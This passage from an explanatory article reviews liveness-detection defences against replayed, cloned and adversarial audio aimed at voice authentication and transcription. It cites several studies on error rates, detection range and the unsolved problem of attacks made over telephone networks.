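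A bank would find those error rates hard to accept. If 10 of every 10,000 calls were attacks, the detector would catch about nine of them and flag more than 1,100 genuine callers. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

The study gives no separate error rate for unseen loudspeakers or phones. The detector never trained on attacks, so in one sense all the attack equipment was new to it. But most of the attack clips had been through that equipment and the genuine clips had not, so the detector may be reacting partly to playback. Testing it on genuine speech played through the same loudspeakers and phones would show how much.

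### Telling a loudspeaker from a mouth

Liveness detection looks for playback deliberately. It could stop a replayed recording or a cloned voice as well as an adversarial example, because all three come from a loudspeaker. The methods differ in what they need:

- *A Continuous Liveness Detection System for Text-independent Speaker Verification*, a 2021 paper about phones, uses differences in arrival time to follow how the source of each sound moves in a person's vocal system. A loudspeaker doesn't reproduce that movement. *A Continuous Liveness Detection System for Text-independent Speaker Verification* (2021) reports a detection rate above 99%, with under 1% of attacks accepted.
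- *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) compares the channels of a smart speaker's microphone array. The resulting pattern stayed similar when a person spoke from 0.6 and 1.2 metres, and differed from that of a phone or tablet playing a recording.
- Other methods that *MagLive* (2024) reviews use radar, wireless signals, or a wearable device that picks up the user's voice as vibration. They add cost, and the wearables only help people who wear them.

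Distance seriously limits many of these methods. *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021) describes a system that sends out a 20 kHz tone and analyses its reflections while a person speaks. With a single microphone, accuracy was 89.55% at 20 centimetres, 76.49% at 60 centimetres and 41.87% at 1 metre. Using a microphone array to focus on the speaker extends the range, but the test involved only one participant.

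Of the detection methods in Abdullah and colleagues' 2020 survey, one worked at 6 centimetres, another worked at 5 metres, and two had no stated range. The researchers estimate that an attacker's loudspeaker could be about 20 feet (6 metres) from a device in an average American room. Beyond a detector's range, the device must either accept speech it can't verify, which lets attacks through, or reject it, which locks out a user on the far side of the room. The researchers considered the 5-metre method the most promising because it also withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

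Liveness detection can also fail when a person is speaking. In the universal perturbation attack on speaker verification, for example, the attacker reads the sentence aloud, so part of the sound comes from a mouth. A transcription service at the end of a call can't use a radar sensor or microphone array in the caller's room, because it receives audio that has already passed through a microphone and a network. The survey found no published defence against attacks over telephone networks.
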